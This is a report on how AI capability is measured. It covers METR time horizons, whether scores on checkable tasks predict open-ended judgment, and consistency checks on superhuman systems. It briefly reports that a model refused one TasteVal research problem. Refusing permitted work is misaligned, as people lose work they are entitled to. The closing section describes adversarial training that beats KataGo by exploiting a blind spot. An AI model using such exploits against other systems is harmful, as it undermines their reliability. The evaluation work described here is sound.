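METR updated its horizons on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The report evaluated public models on a suite with much longer tasks than before and a few tasks that require judgment, and the models did worse on the judgment tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she gave only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40.

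Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. In the earlier suite, when no professional had attempted or completed a task, a METR researcher usually estimated its length, sometimes after consulting an expert. Other projects use AI to make these estimates. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses a language model's estimates of how long a median AI researcher would need without AI assistance.

METR has checked its researchers' estimates of task length on tasks that people later completed. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, as far as METR could determine it. At that accuracy, a task estimated at 40 hours could easily take anywhere from 10 to 160. The check is only possible for tasks that somebody finished, so applying its result to week-long tasks that nobody has done is itself an extrapolation.

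Some of these errors will cancel out across many tasks, but if they are random, the tasks with the longest estimates will include a disproportionate number of overestimates. METR expects this to inflate the time horizons of the strongest models. Its correction for random error tries to remove this effect and lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to under 8, but METR stresses that the size of the correction is very uncertain.

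### Why the doubling time is more reliable than the horizon

ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, treating the human task times as uncertain instead of exact. This widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could really be 17 hours or 92. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

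Both results can be true because the doubling time depends only on the ratios between horizons. If every task takes people 2.3 times as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon is also 2.3 times as long, and the doubling time stays the same. The error only shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon, by about four months if horizons double every 3.6 months.

An error that grows with the length of the task would change the doubling time. If true lengths increased only eightfold whenever METR's lengths increased tenfold, a true doubling would take 4.0 months instead of 3.6. Conversely, if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and real progress would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR's averages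 leave out, raised horizons by 28 to 47%, while most of METR's own adjustments lowered them.

The doubling time is less stable when the tasks change. For models released since 2023, it fell from 165 days to 131 when METR moved to its 228-task suite. Even a well-measured past rate may not continue. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would grow from 40 hours to 1,000 in about 17 months. But Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth models to the 228-task results and found that they matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

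### Whether a 1,000-hour task needs ability or endurance

A long task might be difficult only because it gives so many chances to make a mistake. Suppose a task consists of 1,000 one-hour steps, each of which an ordinary programmer could do, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the result. A system that gets each step right with probability *q* completes the task with probability *q*^1000. If *q* is 99%, its 50% horizon is 69 hours. If *q* rises to 99.9%, the horizon becomes 693 hours, although the system can do only the steps it could do before.

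METR's definition doesn't count a collection of independent short tasks as one long task. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could split the work among themselves. The parts of a long task have to depend on each other. For example, when someone debugs a complex system, each repair may reveal a problem that makes sense only in light of the previous ones, though each repair could still be ordinary work.

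The data suggest that endurance is not the whole explanation. If random slips at a constant rate caused all failures, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6 it was about a tenth, or about a quarter in the analysis that counted every short task as a success. Random slips would also affect all tasks of the same length about equally. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were a coin toss, only one task in 64 would show six successes in six attempts. Evidently, some tasks were beyond the model however quickly people could do them, while others were easy for it.

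A long time horizon does not by itself make a system superhuman. People have completed every task whose length was measured, and the professionals METR timed are not the best experts in the world. A specialist might need two hours for a task that took them eight. A system that finished 1,000 hours of human work in a few days would clearly be superhuman in speed, but a person with enough time could have produced the same result.

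A model could also be superhuman in reliability, since people often fail long tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing AI with the human success rate at each task length instead of with a fixed 50%. But METR gives its human success rates little weight because participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks. The comparison is also extremely sensitive to how quickly the model's advantage shrinks as tasks get longer. Suppose a model's odds of success on one-hour tasks are four times a person's. If this advantage shrinks by 10% with every doubling of length, the person catches up at about 9,000 hours. If it shrinks by 5%, the person catches up at about 137 million hours, and if it doesn't shrink, the person never catches up.

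Real data have produced results of this kind. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* takes its title from one, a horizon of more than 800,000 years. In a reply there, the person who proposed the comparison agreed that the horizons depend heavily on the human baseline, but noted that a stronger baseline moved the estimated date of human-level performance only from early to late 2026. Nobody could set a task that long, and the huge number mostly means that the model and the people in METR's data had similar success rates over a wide range of task lengths.

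A scale based on human completion times cannot rate work that people cannot do. Mathematicians have tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, but that is not a completion time, because none of them has finished. An evaluator could assign the proof a length of one million hours, but no observation would show that this estimate was better than ten million. Extra hours also have different effects in different jobs. They let a programmer build a larger program, but they don't help a radiologist find a tumour that no human eye can see.

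## Whether success on checkable tasks predicts success on the rest

If no radiologist can see a tumour, the difficulty of finding it can't be measured by how many hours a person would need, but a model might still be good at finding such tumours. If one general ability explains why the model does well at mathematics and programming, that ability may also help it read scans. Scores on tasks that people can check would then be evidence of how well the model does on tasks that they can't check.

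There is fairly strong evidence that models have something like a general ability. The studies by Desai and colleagues and by Kearns showed that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places many benchmarks on a single scale, which would make little sense if success on one were unrelated to success on the rest.

The pattern also has a plausible explanation. Writing a proof, debugging a program and drafting a contract all involve keeping track of assumptions and noticing contradictions, so a model that learned to do this from mathematics would not have to learn it again for law. If scores on some tasks help predict scores on another, it seems natural to extend the prediction to a task that nobody knows how to score.

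Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that every measure of AI capability is related to capability but not identical with it. On any scale, one more point may represent more improvement at some levels than at others. This is a serious problem for inferring an equally large gain in strategy from a large gain in mathematics, but less of one for the modest claim that a model that is better at mathematics is probably better at strategy too.

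### Every task in the correlation had a score

Correlations can only include tasks that have scores. The data behind *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* include FrontierMath, GPQA, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, all of which have answer keys. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that METR's time-horizon suite, like most AI benchmarks, uses tasks that are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify.

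Developers choose training tasks by whether they can be scored, so scorable tasks are not a random sample of all tasks, and success on them may not predict success on the rest. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to the correct ones. Because the method needs a program to check answers, developers have used it mostly for mathematics and code. Benchmark designers want automatic checks to save labour, and they end up with the same kinds of task.

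Suppose a model's score on a checkable task depends on a general ability *g*, a skill *v* that comes from training with automatic rewards, and something peculiar to the task. On an uncheckable task, *v* doesn't help. If these parts vary independently between models, and we choose units in which every score has a variance of 1, the correlation between two checkable tasks is

Var(*g*) + Var(*v*),

but the correlation between a checkable task and an uncheckable one is only Var(*g*). The table shows three possibilities.

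| Var(*g*) | Var(*v*) | Correlation between two checkable tasks | Correlation between a checkable and an uncheckable task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Benchmark data fill in only the third column, which is the same in every row. Adding another hundred checkable benchmarks would make the 0.8 estimate more precise, but it would not show how strongly checkable scores correlate with performance on the uncheckable task. If that correlation were 0.8, checkable scores would account for 64% of the variation between models on the uncheckable task, compared with 16% if it were 0.4.

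Trends over time are even less reliable than comparisons between models. If a new generation of models gains four points of ability that helps only on checkable tasks and one point of ability that helps on all tasks, its checkable scores rise by five points and its uncheckable performance by one. Correlations across several years also overstate how closely two abilities are related. Among schoolchildren of all ages, height correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age, but among ten-year-olds, height barely predicts vocabulary. Almost all AI abilities improved between 2023 and 2026, so almost any two will correlate over that period.

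The general-ability view, in the first row of the table, may still be right. To find out, someone has to score open-ended work by other means, usually by paying experts to read it.

### What automatic rewards leave out

The most direct test would compare two copies of the same model, one of them trained further on mathematics and code with automatic rewards. Experts would judge the copies' open-ended work without knowing which copy produced it. If the trained copy improved greatly at mathematics but not at all at strategy, the gains would be mostly *v*.

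Existing models provide less direct evidence. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up similarly on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Progress did not accelerate on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks, even though a program can score those too. Epoch suggests that this is because models attempt them without external tools, which recent training has not focused on. The data from before reasoning models cover only about a year, so the analysis could easily have missed a change. If Epoch's explanation is right, faster progress depends on how closely a task resembles the training tasks, not just on whether its answers can be checked.

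Models could also do better on checkable tasks for reasons other than training. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a forum post based on reading models' attempts at METR's tasks, discusses tasks on which a model can "hill-climb" by making a change, checking whether the result improved, and repeating. The post's author thinks such tasks are probably very common in training data but are also inherently easier for models. People find it easier to tune a radio than to compose a song for the same reason.

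Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much of what people value an automatic reward could capture at all. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields, together with records of how people had judged them, such as whether a project merged a code change, a conference accepted a paper or readers voted for a story. They then predicted those judgments from three kinds of information:

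- measurements that a program can make, such as how many failing tests a code change fixes
- those measurements plus a language model's ratings on written criteria, such as whether a paper compares its method with suitable alternatives
- the full text, from which a model could learn patterns that nobody had put into words.

In coding, mathematics, law and journalism, programs and written criteria together captured at least 85% of the preference that the full model could predict. In humour, fiction and peer review they captured between 61% and 85%. On some mathematics and software tasks they still missed about a quarter of that preference, because people judge a proof or a program on more than correctness.

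When Spangher and colleagues put more weight on the stated criteria, their models lost more of the unstated part of people's preferences, but the reverse did not happen. A developer who trains a model on a written marking scheme might likewise get work that meets every criterion but that readers like less. This is only an analogy, because the study's models predicted preferences and had not learned to write from such rewards. The 85% figure gives the optimists some support, because if written criteria cover most of what lawyers value in a legal text, training on those criteria could improve most of what they value.

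### Judging research ideas and arguments

METR has started to limit its claims to checkable work. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". METR based this mainly on a constrained version of NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and on information from Anthropic.

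The judgment tasks that Kinniment and colleagues included in METR's November 2026 update are closer to work that is hard to check. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. Accounts differ on whether any of the designs were useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, states that METR's employees considered none of them useful. Even if a few designs were borderline, the models would still have done much worse on this task than on programming, where the same update found that they could complete week-long tasks.

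To compare this with human performance, we would need to know how often METR's researchers find a colleague's first design useful. The maintainers in METR's coding study often rejected good human work, so the rate for something as open-ended as a new evaluation could be well below 100%. It is unlikely to be near zero, because METR's researchers design evaluations for a living.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), on which it had tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September (METR, 2026). According to *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which also uses the dataset, it contains 287 positions and 763 human-written critiques of them. A reference rater marked each critique from 0 to 1 on each of seven qualities, including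 overall quality, strength, correctness and clarity. A model marks the same critiques, and its error is a weighted sum of the differences between its marks and the rater's.

For a reasonably clear critique, overall quality has a weight of 0.5, and the product of centrality and strength has a weight of 0.2. Suppose the rater gives a critique 0.8 overall, 0.9 for centrality and 0.8 for strength. A model gives it 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, but agrees with the rater on everything else. The model's error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2 × (0.72 − 0.30), or about 0.23.

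Answers are scored against the rater's marks, so the result is good evidence that models are worse than people at predicting how a careful person will judge an argument. It is weaker evidence that models are worse at judging arguments themselves, and no score on this dataset could establish that they are superhuman at it.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found a similar gap in judging research proposals. Its benchmark has 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and a model has to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time at its highest reasoning setting and 48% at its lowest. The estimate for human researchers was 77%. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about ten points either way, so even 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing.

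The researchers' 77% doesn't show how well a researcher working alone would have done, because they discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The benchmark also kept only judgments they felt strongly about. In the discussion of the *TASTE* post, a commenter asked whether the researchers had agreed better than chance only after discussing their disagreements, which the models never did. The reply confirmed this, but defended varying the models' reasoning effort as the more principled way to give them extra thought.

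### Research experiments with a quick score

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports a much more favourable result for AI. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but tests only the last two. It has eight problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts.

To separate choosing good experiments from programming them, the test has a coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, write all the experiment code. The model under test describes an experiment to the agent, which runs it on a single advanced chip and reports the result. The model then decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours of computing or 120 hours have passed.

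Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. After paid time to study the relevant literature, at least two experts attempted each problem with the same coding agent and limits. They could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best human attempt on each problem became the baseline.

If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), equivalent to matching the expert's final score after about 17 of the 40 hours. Each run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The average covers seven of the eight problems, because the model refused to attempt one. It is also partly indirect, because Jaffe and Sherburn compared the newest models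 with Claude Opus 5.0 and then converted the result into a comparison with experts.

This is a tougher human baseline than most, although the best of a handful of attempts may still fall short of the best researcher in the field. It is harder to say which part of judgment the result covers. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a forum post about an earlier benchmark, distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing a problem to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. TasteVal gives everyone the problem. It also lets them track their progress, since scoring typically takes less than ten minutes and the models see a score that closely predicts the final one.

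Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the quick score matters by hiding it on four of the problems. They told the models that a score existed but not how it would be calculated. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had always worked with the score visible, so the comparison also put the models at a disadvantage. If hiding the score also halved the experts' efficiency, Opus 5.0 would still be about level with them.

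The models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often built one from public data that resembled its guess at the hidden test's contents. Opus 4.5 usually set aside some of its training data, but scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly. The standard version of TasteVal removes the need to work out a good measure of success, which is an important part of research.

TasteVal also can't show whether models have original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model compare 540 of the models' final solutions with the published literature, and none contained a major new component. Neither did any of the experts' solutions, of which 72% combined known methods, 20% adjusted a standard recipe and 8% modified a known component. Careful combination and tuning evidently work well on these problems, and people and models can both do them.

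Even within this narrower skill, the models won without having better judgment in every respect. The strongest experts repeated an experiment to measure how much its result varied, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Models were also only moderately good at predicting experimental results. Across 1,173 experiments, the latest models' prediction error was about halfway between the error from simply predicting the previous score again and the smallest error that random variation allows.

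The speed of progress depends heavily on how it is measured. Since December 2025, the leading models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final solutions, scored from 0 (a deliberately weak solution) to 1 (the best expert's solution), has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Both figures come from the same problems and largely the same runs, so the difference between them illustrates Lewis's complaint about scales.

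Jaffe and Sherburn calculated what the faster figure would imply for a forecast called the AI Futures Model. Using that figure raised the forecast's probability of runaway progress from improving research taste alone from 51% to 88%, and moved the median arrival of superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, which assumes that taste improves as fast in large research projects as on problems with a ten-minute score. They acknowledge that skill at choosing problems may improve more slowly.

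*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, another forum post, gives the usual argument for expecting slower progress. Even peer reviewers often can't tell how important a research idea will be. Only its real-world impact over time can show this, and judge models can't replace that test. Such slow and noisy feedback makes models harder to train. But researchers also learn taste from this kind of feedback, so they may be easier to beat than experts who learn from clear results.

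### Decisions in European companies

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) tested models on business decisions, which can't be scored quickly. Forty-seven experts wrote 413 questions based on real cases in finance, marketing, business and product management. Each question came with a checklist of five to ten things a good answer would do. For a German personnel decision, for example, the checklist might include consulting the works council, which represents employees.

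Two experts graded every answer without knowing which model had written it. An answer counted as solving the question if it averaged at least 3 out of 5 for general qualities such as reasoning and clarity, and met at least 60% of the checklist. For 33 of the questions, the graders also marked an answer by a human expert.

| | Questions solved | General quality (out of 5) | Checklist met |
|---|---|---|---|
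| Human expert (33 questions) | 92.4% | 4.33 | 94.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.9% | 4.14 | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 3.91 | 58.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 3.78 | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 3.64 | 47.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 3.41 | 42.9% |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 3.04 | 37.8% |

The gap between the experts and Claude Fable 5 is 33 points on the checklist but only 0.19 points on general quality. The experts had an advantage on the checklist because they had also written the questions and the checklists. Arnal and colleagues also made the checklists hard for models by having the experts revise each question or its checklist, about 30 times on average, until a weaker model met no more than 60% of the checklist. Some of the final requirements may therefore be things that one expert happened to think of and another expert would also have missed.

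The experts' rankings are stronger evidence of a human lead because they do not depend on the pass mark. When graders ranked all seven answers by preference, they put the human answer first 74% of the time. However, graders who had just worked through a checklist may have favoured answers that followed it. A fairer test would use answers by experts who had never seen the checklist, and would let the models use the search tools an adviser would have.

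EuroExec also gives some support to the idea of general ability. Models that reasoned better also tended to give more practical advice and know more about local rules, and the models ranked similarly in all four fields, except that GPT-5.5 did worse in finance. So open-ended tasks seem to share a common factor, just as checkable ones do. But six models are too few to tell whether it is the same factor. Even a measured correlation of 0.8 between EuroExec and a coding benchmark would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to 0.98.

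### Results that would change the argument

A larger version of EuroExec could estimate the missing correlation. About 20 models would usually be enough to tell a correlation of 0.8 from one of 0.4. The models should all come from the same few months, so that general progress over time doesn't produce a correlation by itself. Arnal and colleagues found that 150 questions were enough to rank their six models reliably. At their pace of grading, 150 questions and 20 models would take about 5,000 hours of expert time, not much more than the 4,000 they spent. A correlation near 0.8 would be evidence that checkable scores reflect general ability more than trained skill, and one near zero would be evidence of the opposite.

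The experiment with two copies of one model would be more informative still, because it would separate the effect of training from other differences between models. If the reward-trained copy clearly did better on business decisions or research proposals, that would be the best evidence that such training improves judgment beyond the tasks it can score. If that copy improved only in mathematics and code, further progress on those benchmarks would be a poor reason to expect progress elsewhere.

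For research taste, the easiest next step is to give human experts the version of TasteVal that hides the score. If they lost much less than half their efficiency, the models' lead would depend on quick feedback. Testing how well researchers and models choose problems would take years. Both would propose projects, a funder would support a random selection from each group, and people would later compare the results.

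Nearly all of these tests rely on people to recognise good work. Even if scores on checkable tasks had a correlation of 0.8 with experts' ratings of business plans, that correlation would fall once a model's plans became better than the experts could appreciate.

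## Testing by consistency when no answer is known

An evaluator who can't tell whether an answer is right may still be able to tell that two answers can't both be right. A consistency check tests whether a system's answers to related questions can all be true together. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed it as a way for people to evaluate systems that are better than they are. The evaluator looks for a relation *P* between inputs that guarantees a relation *Q* between the true answers:

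*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) ⟹ *Q*(*y*₁, *y*₂, …).

The evaluator doesn't need to know any of the true answers *y*. If the system's answers break *Q*, at least one of them must be wrong.

Suppose that before the 2026 football World Cup, a forecaster gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning but a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. No team can win without surviving the group stage, so Argentina's chance of surviving it can't be lower than its chance of winning. At least one forecast was wrong, but the check doesn't show which. The first forecast was wrong if the true chances were 20% and 40%, the second was wrong if they were 50% and 90%, and both were wrong if they were 15% and 85%.

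A bettor could exploit this contradiction. At the forecaster's odds, the bettor sells for 50p a ticket that pays £1 if Argentina wins the cup, and buys for 40p a ticket that pays £1 if Argentina survives the group stage. If Argentina goes out in the group stage, neither ticket pays and the bettor keeps 10p. If Argentina wins the cup, the two payments cancel and the bettor again keeps 10p. If Argentina survives the group stage but doesn't win, the bettor makes £1.10. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a bettor can guarantee a profit against a set of forecasts exactly when no single assignment of probabilities fits them all. The largest profit that a bettor can guarantee is therefore a natural measure of inconsistency.

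Contradictions also put a minimum on error. One of Argentina's two forecasts is ten points higher than the other when it should be no higher, so at least one must be five or more points from the true probability. If a system contradicts itself on 10% of separate pairs of yes/no questions, at least 5% of its answers are wrong.

Contradictory answers would refute a claim that a model is almost perfectly accurate, but not necessarily a claim that it is better than people, who also contradict themselves. The maintainers in METR's coding study did so. Betting markets can contradict themselves too. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes an AI model spotting a contradiction in a weather market, which gave "more than 3 inches" a higher price than "more than 2 inches".

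### Chess positions that should have the same value

Some chess positions are exactly equivalent under the rules, even when no person knows how good they are. Fluri and colleagues used such positions to test Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program. Leela rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), so a rating of 0 means an expected score of 50% and a rating of 0.5 means 75%.

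Four checks tested whether the chess engine Leela rates positions consistently. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't change the rating. Giving each player the other's position shouldn't change it either. If a player has only one legal move, the position should be worth the same before and after it. The rating should also barely change after a player makes the move Leela recommends.

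| Check | Positions | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | Ratings differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 synthetic | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 from real games | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 from real games | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Players' positions exchanged | 400,000 from real games | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Most of these differences are too small to matter. The 20.2% is also high partly because the researchers compared several versions of each board and counted the largest difference. But Leela seriously misjudged at least one version of about 180 positions, or 0.09% of the 200,000. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%. After the move, the estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

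These failures show that a program can be far better than people overall and still make individual mistakes that a beginner can recognise. They don't count against the claim that Leela is superhuman, since grandmasters would probably fail these checks more often, though the study didn't test them.

When Leela searched eight times as many positions per move, failures on recommended moves fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the difference. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites a later study of Stockfish, another leading chess program, which found that each position has a search depth beyond which such differences disappear.

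Random testing can miss the worst failures. Fluri and colleagues also used a directed search, which repeatedly selected the boards that Leela rated most inconsistently, combined them and altered them slightly. This search found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling. Leela's ratings differed by more than 0.75 on about 45 of the search's 50,000 boards, compared with about 5 in a random sample of the same size.

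Language models do much worse on such checks. Hu and colleagues had six of them, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rate 500 pawnless positions before and after rotating the board 180 degrees. Even the most consistent model's two ratings were within three pawns of each other on only 10.6% of the positions. The models often rejected the rotated position as illegal, for example by claiming that White had two kings. Much of the failure may therefore come from misreading chess notation rather than poor judgement of positions. Five of the six models also answered without extended reasoning, and newer models may do better.

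### Forecasts that contradict each other

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 about events whose outcomes nobody yet knew. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 100%, and rewording a question shouldn't change the answer. Some quantities can move in only one direction, such as the world record for the men's 100 metres, which can't get slower. The most complex check used Bayes' rule, which requires that

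*P*(*A* | *B*) *P*(*B*) = *P*(*B* | *A*) *P*(*A*),

where *P*(*A* | *B*) is the probability of *A* if *B* happens. The table shows how often each model broke a rule by a wide margin.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Reworded question | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Change in one direction only | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 was more consistent on every check, though only slightly on Bayes' rule. Prompting it to first consider the opposite question cut its failures on opposites to 2.9% but didn't help with reworded questions or Bayes' rule.

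Newer models still give contradictory forecasts. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 with web search. The probabilities the model gave to an event and its opposite should have summed to 100%, but the sum was off by about 22 percentage points (root mean square).

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) compared 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. The models saw a share's last 60 daily returns and estimated the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. Each model answered the 14 questions about a share in separate conversations. One model gave 40.00% to one range, 38.33% to the range next to it, and 81.67% to the two combined, which should have been 78.33%.

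They measure inconsistency by the guaranteed profit per unit staked. To make a set of forecasts consistent, at least one forecast must move by this amount, and none has to move further. The average ranged from 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 models are newer than GPT-OSS-120B but were less consistent, at least at their default reasoning settings.

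Andrews and Sarkar then examined GPT-OSS-120B more closely. It gave identical answers in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so its contradictions weren't mainly random. Irrelevant remarks, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way," made its forecasts less consistent. Asking all 14 related questions at once removed nearly all the inconsistency, but users who ask one question at a time wouldn't get that benefit.

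### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Evaluators can measure consistency before the outcome is known, so it would be more useful if it predicted accuracy. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does, using events whose outcomes had since become known. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower scores are better.

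More consistent forecasters were generally more accurate, but the strength of the relationship depended on the check. The best check tested whether the probability that two events would both happen equaled the probability of the first multiplied by that of the second given the first. Violations of this rule had a correlation with the Brier score, which is higher for less accurate forecasts, of 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. When the check was whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to 1, the correlation was 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on the news questions, so on the news questions the more consistent forecasters were, if anything, less accurate.

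Combining all ten checks gave correlations of 0.62 and 0.49 for a measure based on betting profits, and 0.85 and 0.66 for a statistical measure. The models' error rates on MMLU also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. The checks therefore partly reflect the fact that stronger models do better at most things, as Paleka and colleagues acknowledge.

Andrews and Sarkar found an even closer match, a rank correlation of 0.91 between consistency and accuracy across their 15 models. However, some of the models may have seen the share prices in training, which would distort their accuracy scores. The correlation also comes from both strong and weak models, so it may not hold among forecasters that are all better than people. Applying it to them would be another upward extrapolation.

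Making a forecaster more consistent doesn't reliably make it more accurate. To explain why, Yuan and colleagues use the example of a model that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning an election by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The smallest change that makes these forecasts consistent is to set both to 45%. This improves both forecasts if the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, but if they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast wrong when it had been exactly right.

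They compared several ways to repair GPT-5.1's forecasts. The last column covers chains of events in which each event implies the next, such as these two election results.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning behind related forecasts | −9.3% | −82.5% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −53.5% |
| Smallest change that makes the forecasts consistent | −2.8% | −100% |
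| Language model without special training | +4.0% | −100% |

The last method removed every contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate. The trained model's improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7% when it couldn't see the original forecaster's reasoning, so most of the benefit came from combining evidence rather than from consistency.

Training for accuracy doesn't guarantee consistency either. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training a small model to forecast reduced its contradictions by 15% overall, measured by the profit a bettor could make from them. But contradictions between its forecasts for an event and for the opposite outcome rose by 46%.

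### Legal decisions

Even when people disagree about the right legal decision, it is clear that a worse criminal record shouldn't help a suspect get bail. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide on bail for 1,560 suspects, then asked again with their criminal records changed. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail with the original record but granted it with a worse one.

They also tested a model trained to predict whether courts would find a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact rarely changed its prediction. Rewording the fact it weighted most heavily reversed half of its "no violation" predictions, but only 7% of its "violation" predictions. As in chess, targeting the system's weak points revealed far more failures than random testing.

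These models are old, and later studies tested different legal tasks, so we can't tell from those studies how much the bail results would improve today. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that models' judgements about the ordinary meaning of legal language changed with the form of the question, though most of the models it tested had little training beyond predicting text. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) describes current legal AI systems as still sensitive to legally irrelevant details. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested models on labelling parts of contracts. In two of the test conditions, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave different labels in 7% to 10% of comparisons between repeated requests.

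The weak point of a legal consistency check is often the rule that defines a contradiction. Few people would argue that a longer criminal record should help a suspect get bail, but a lawyer might argue that a reworded fact has a slightly different legal meaning. If the lawyer is right, a different answer from the model isn't a contradiction. Fluri and colleagues checked their rewordings by hand and still warned that they might have missed some faulty ones.

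### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak player

Average-case performance is how well a system does on typical inputs, and worst-case performance is how well it does on the inputs it handles worst. Burden asks whether a chess system that could beat a world champion but lose to an amateur would be "good at chess". Something close to this has happened in the board game Go.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their program practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. It learned to win more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It wins by getting KataGo to leave a large ring of stones open to capture.

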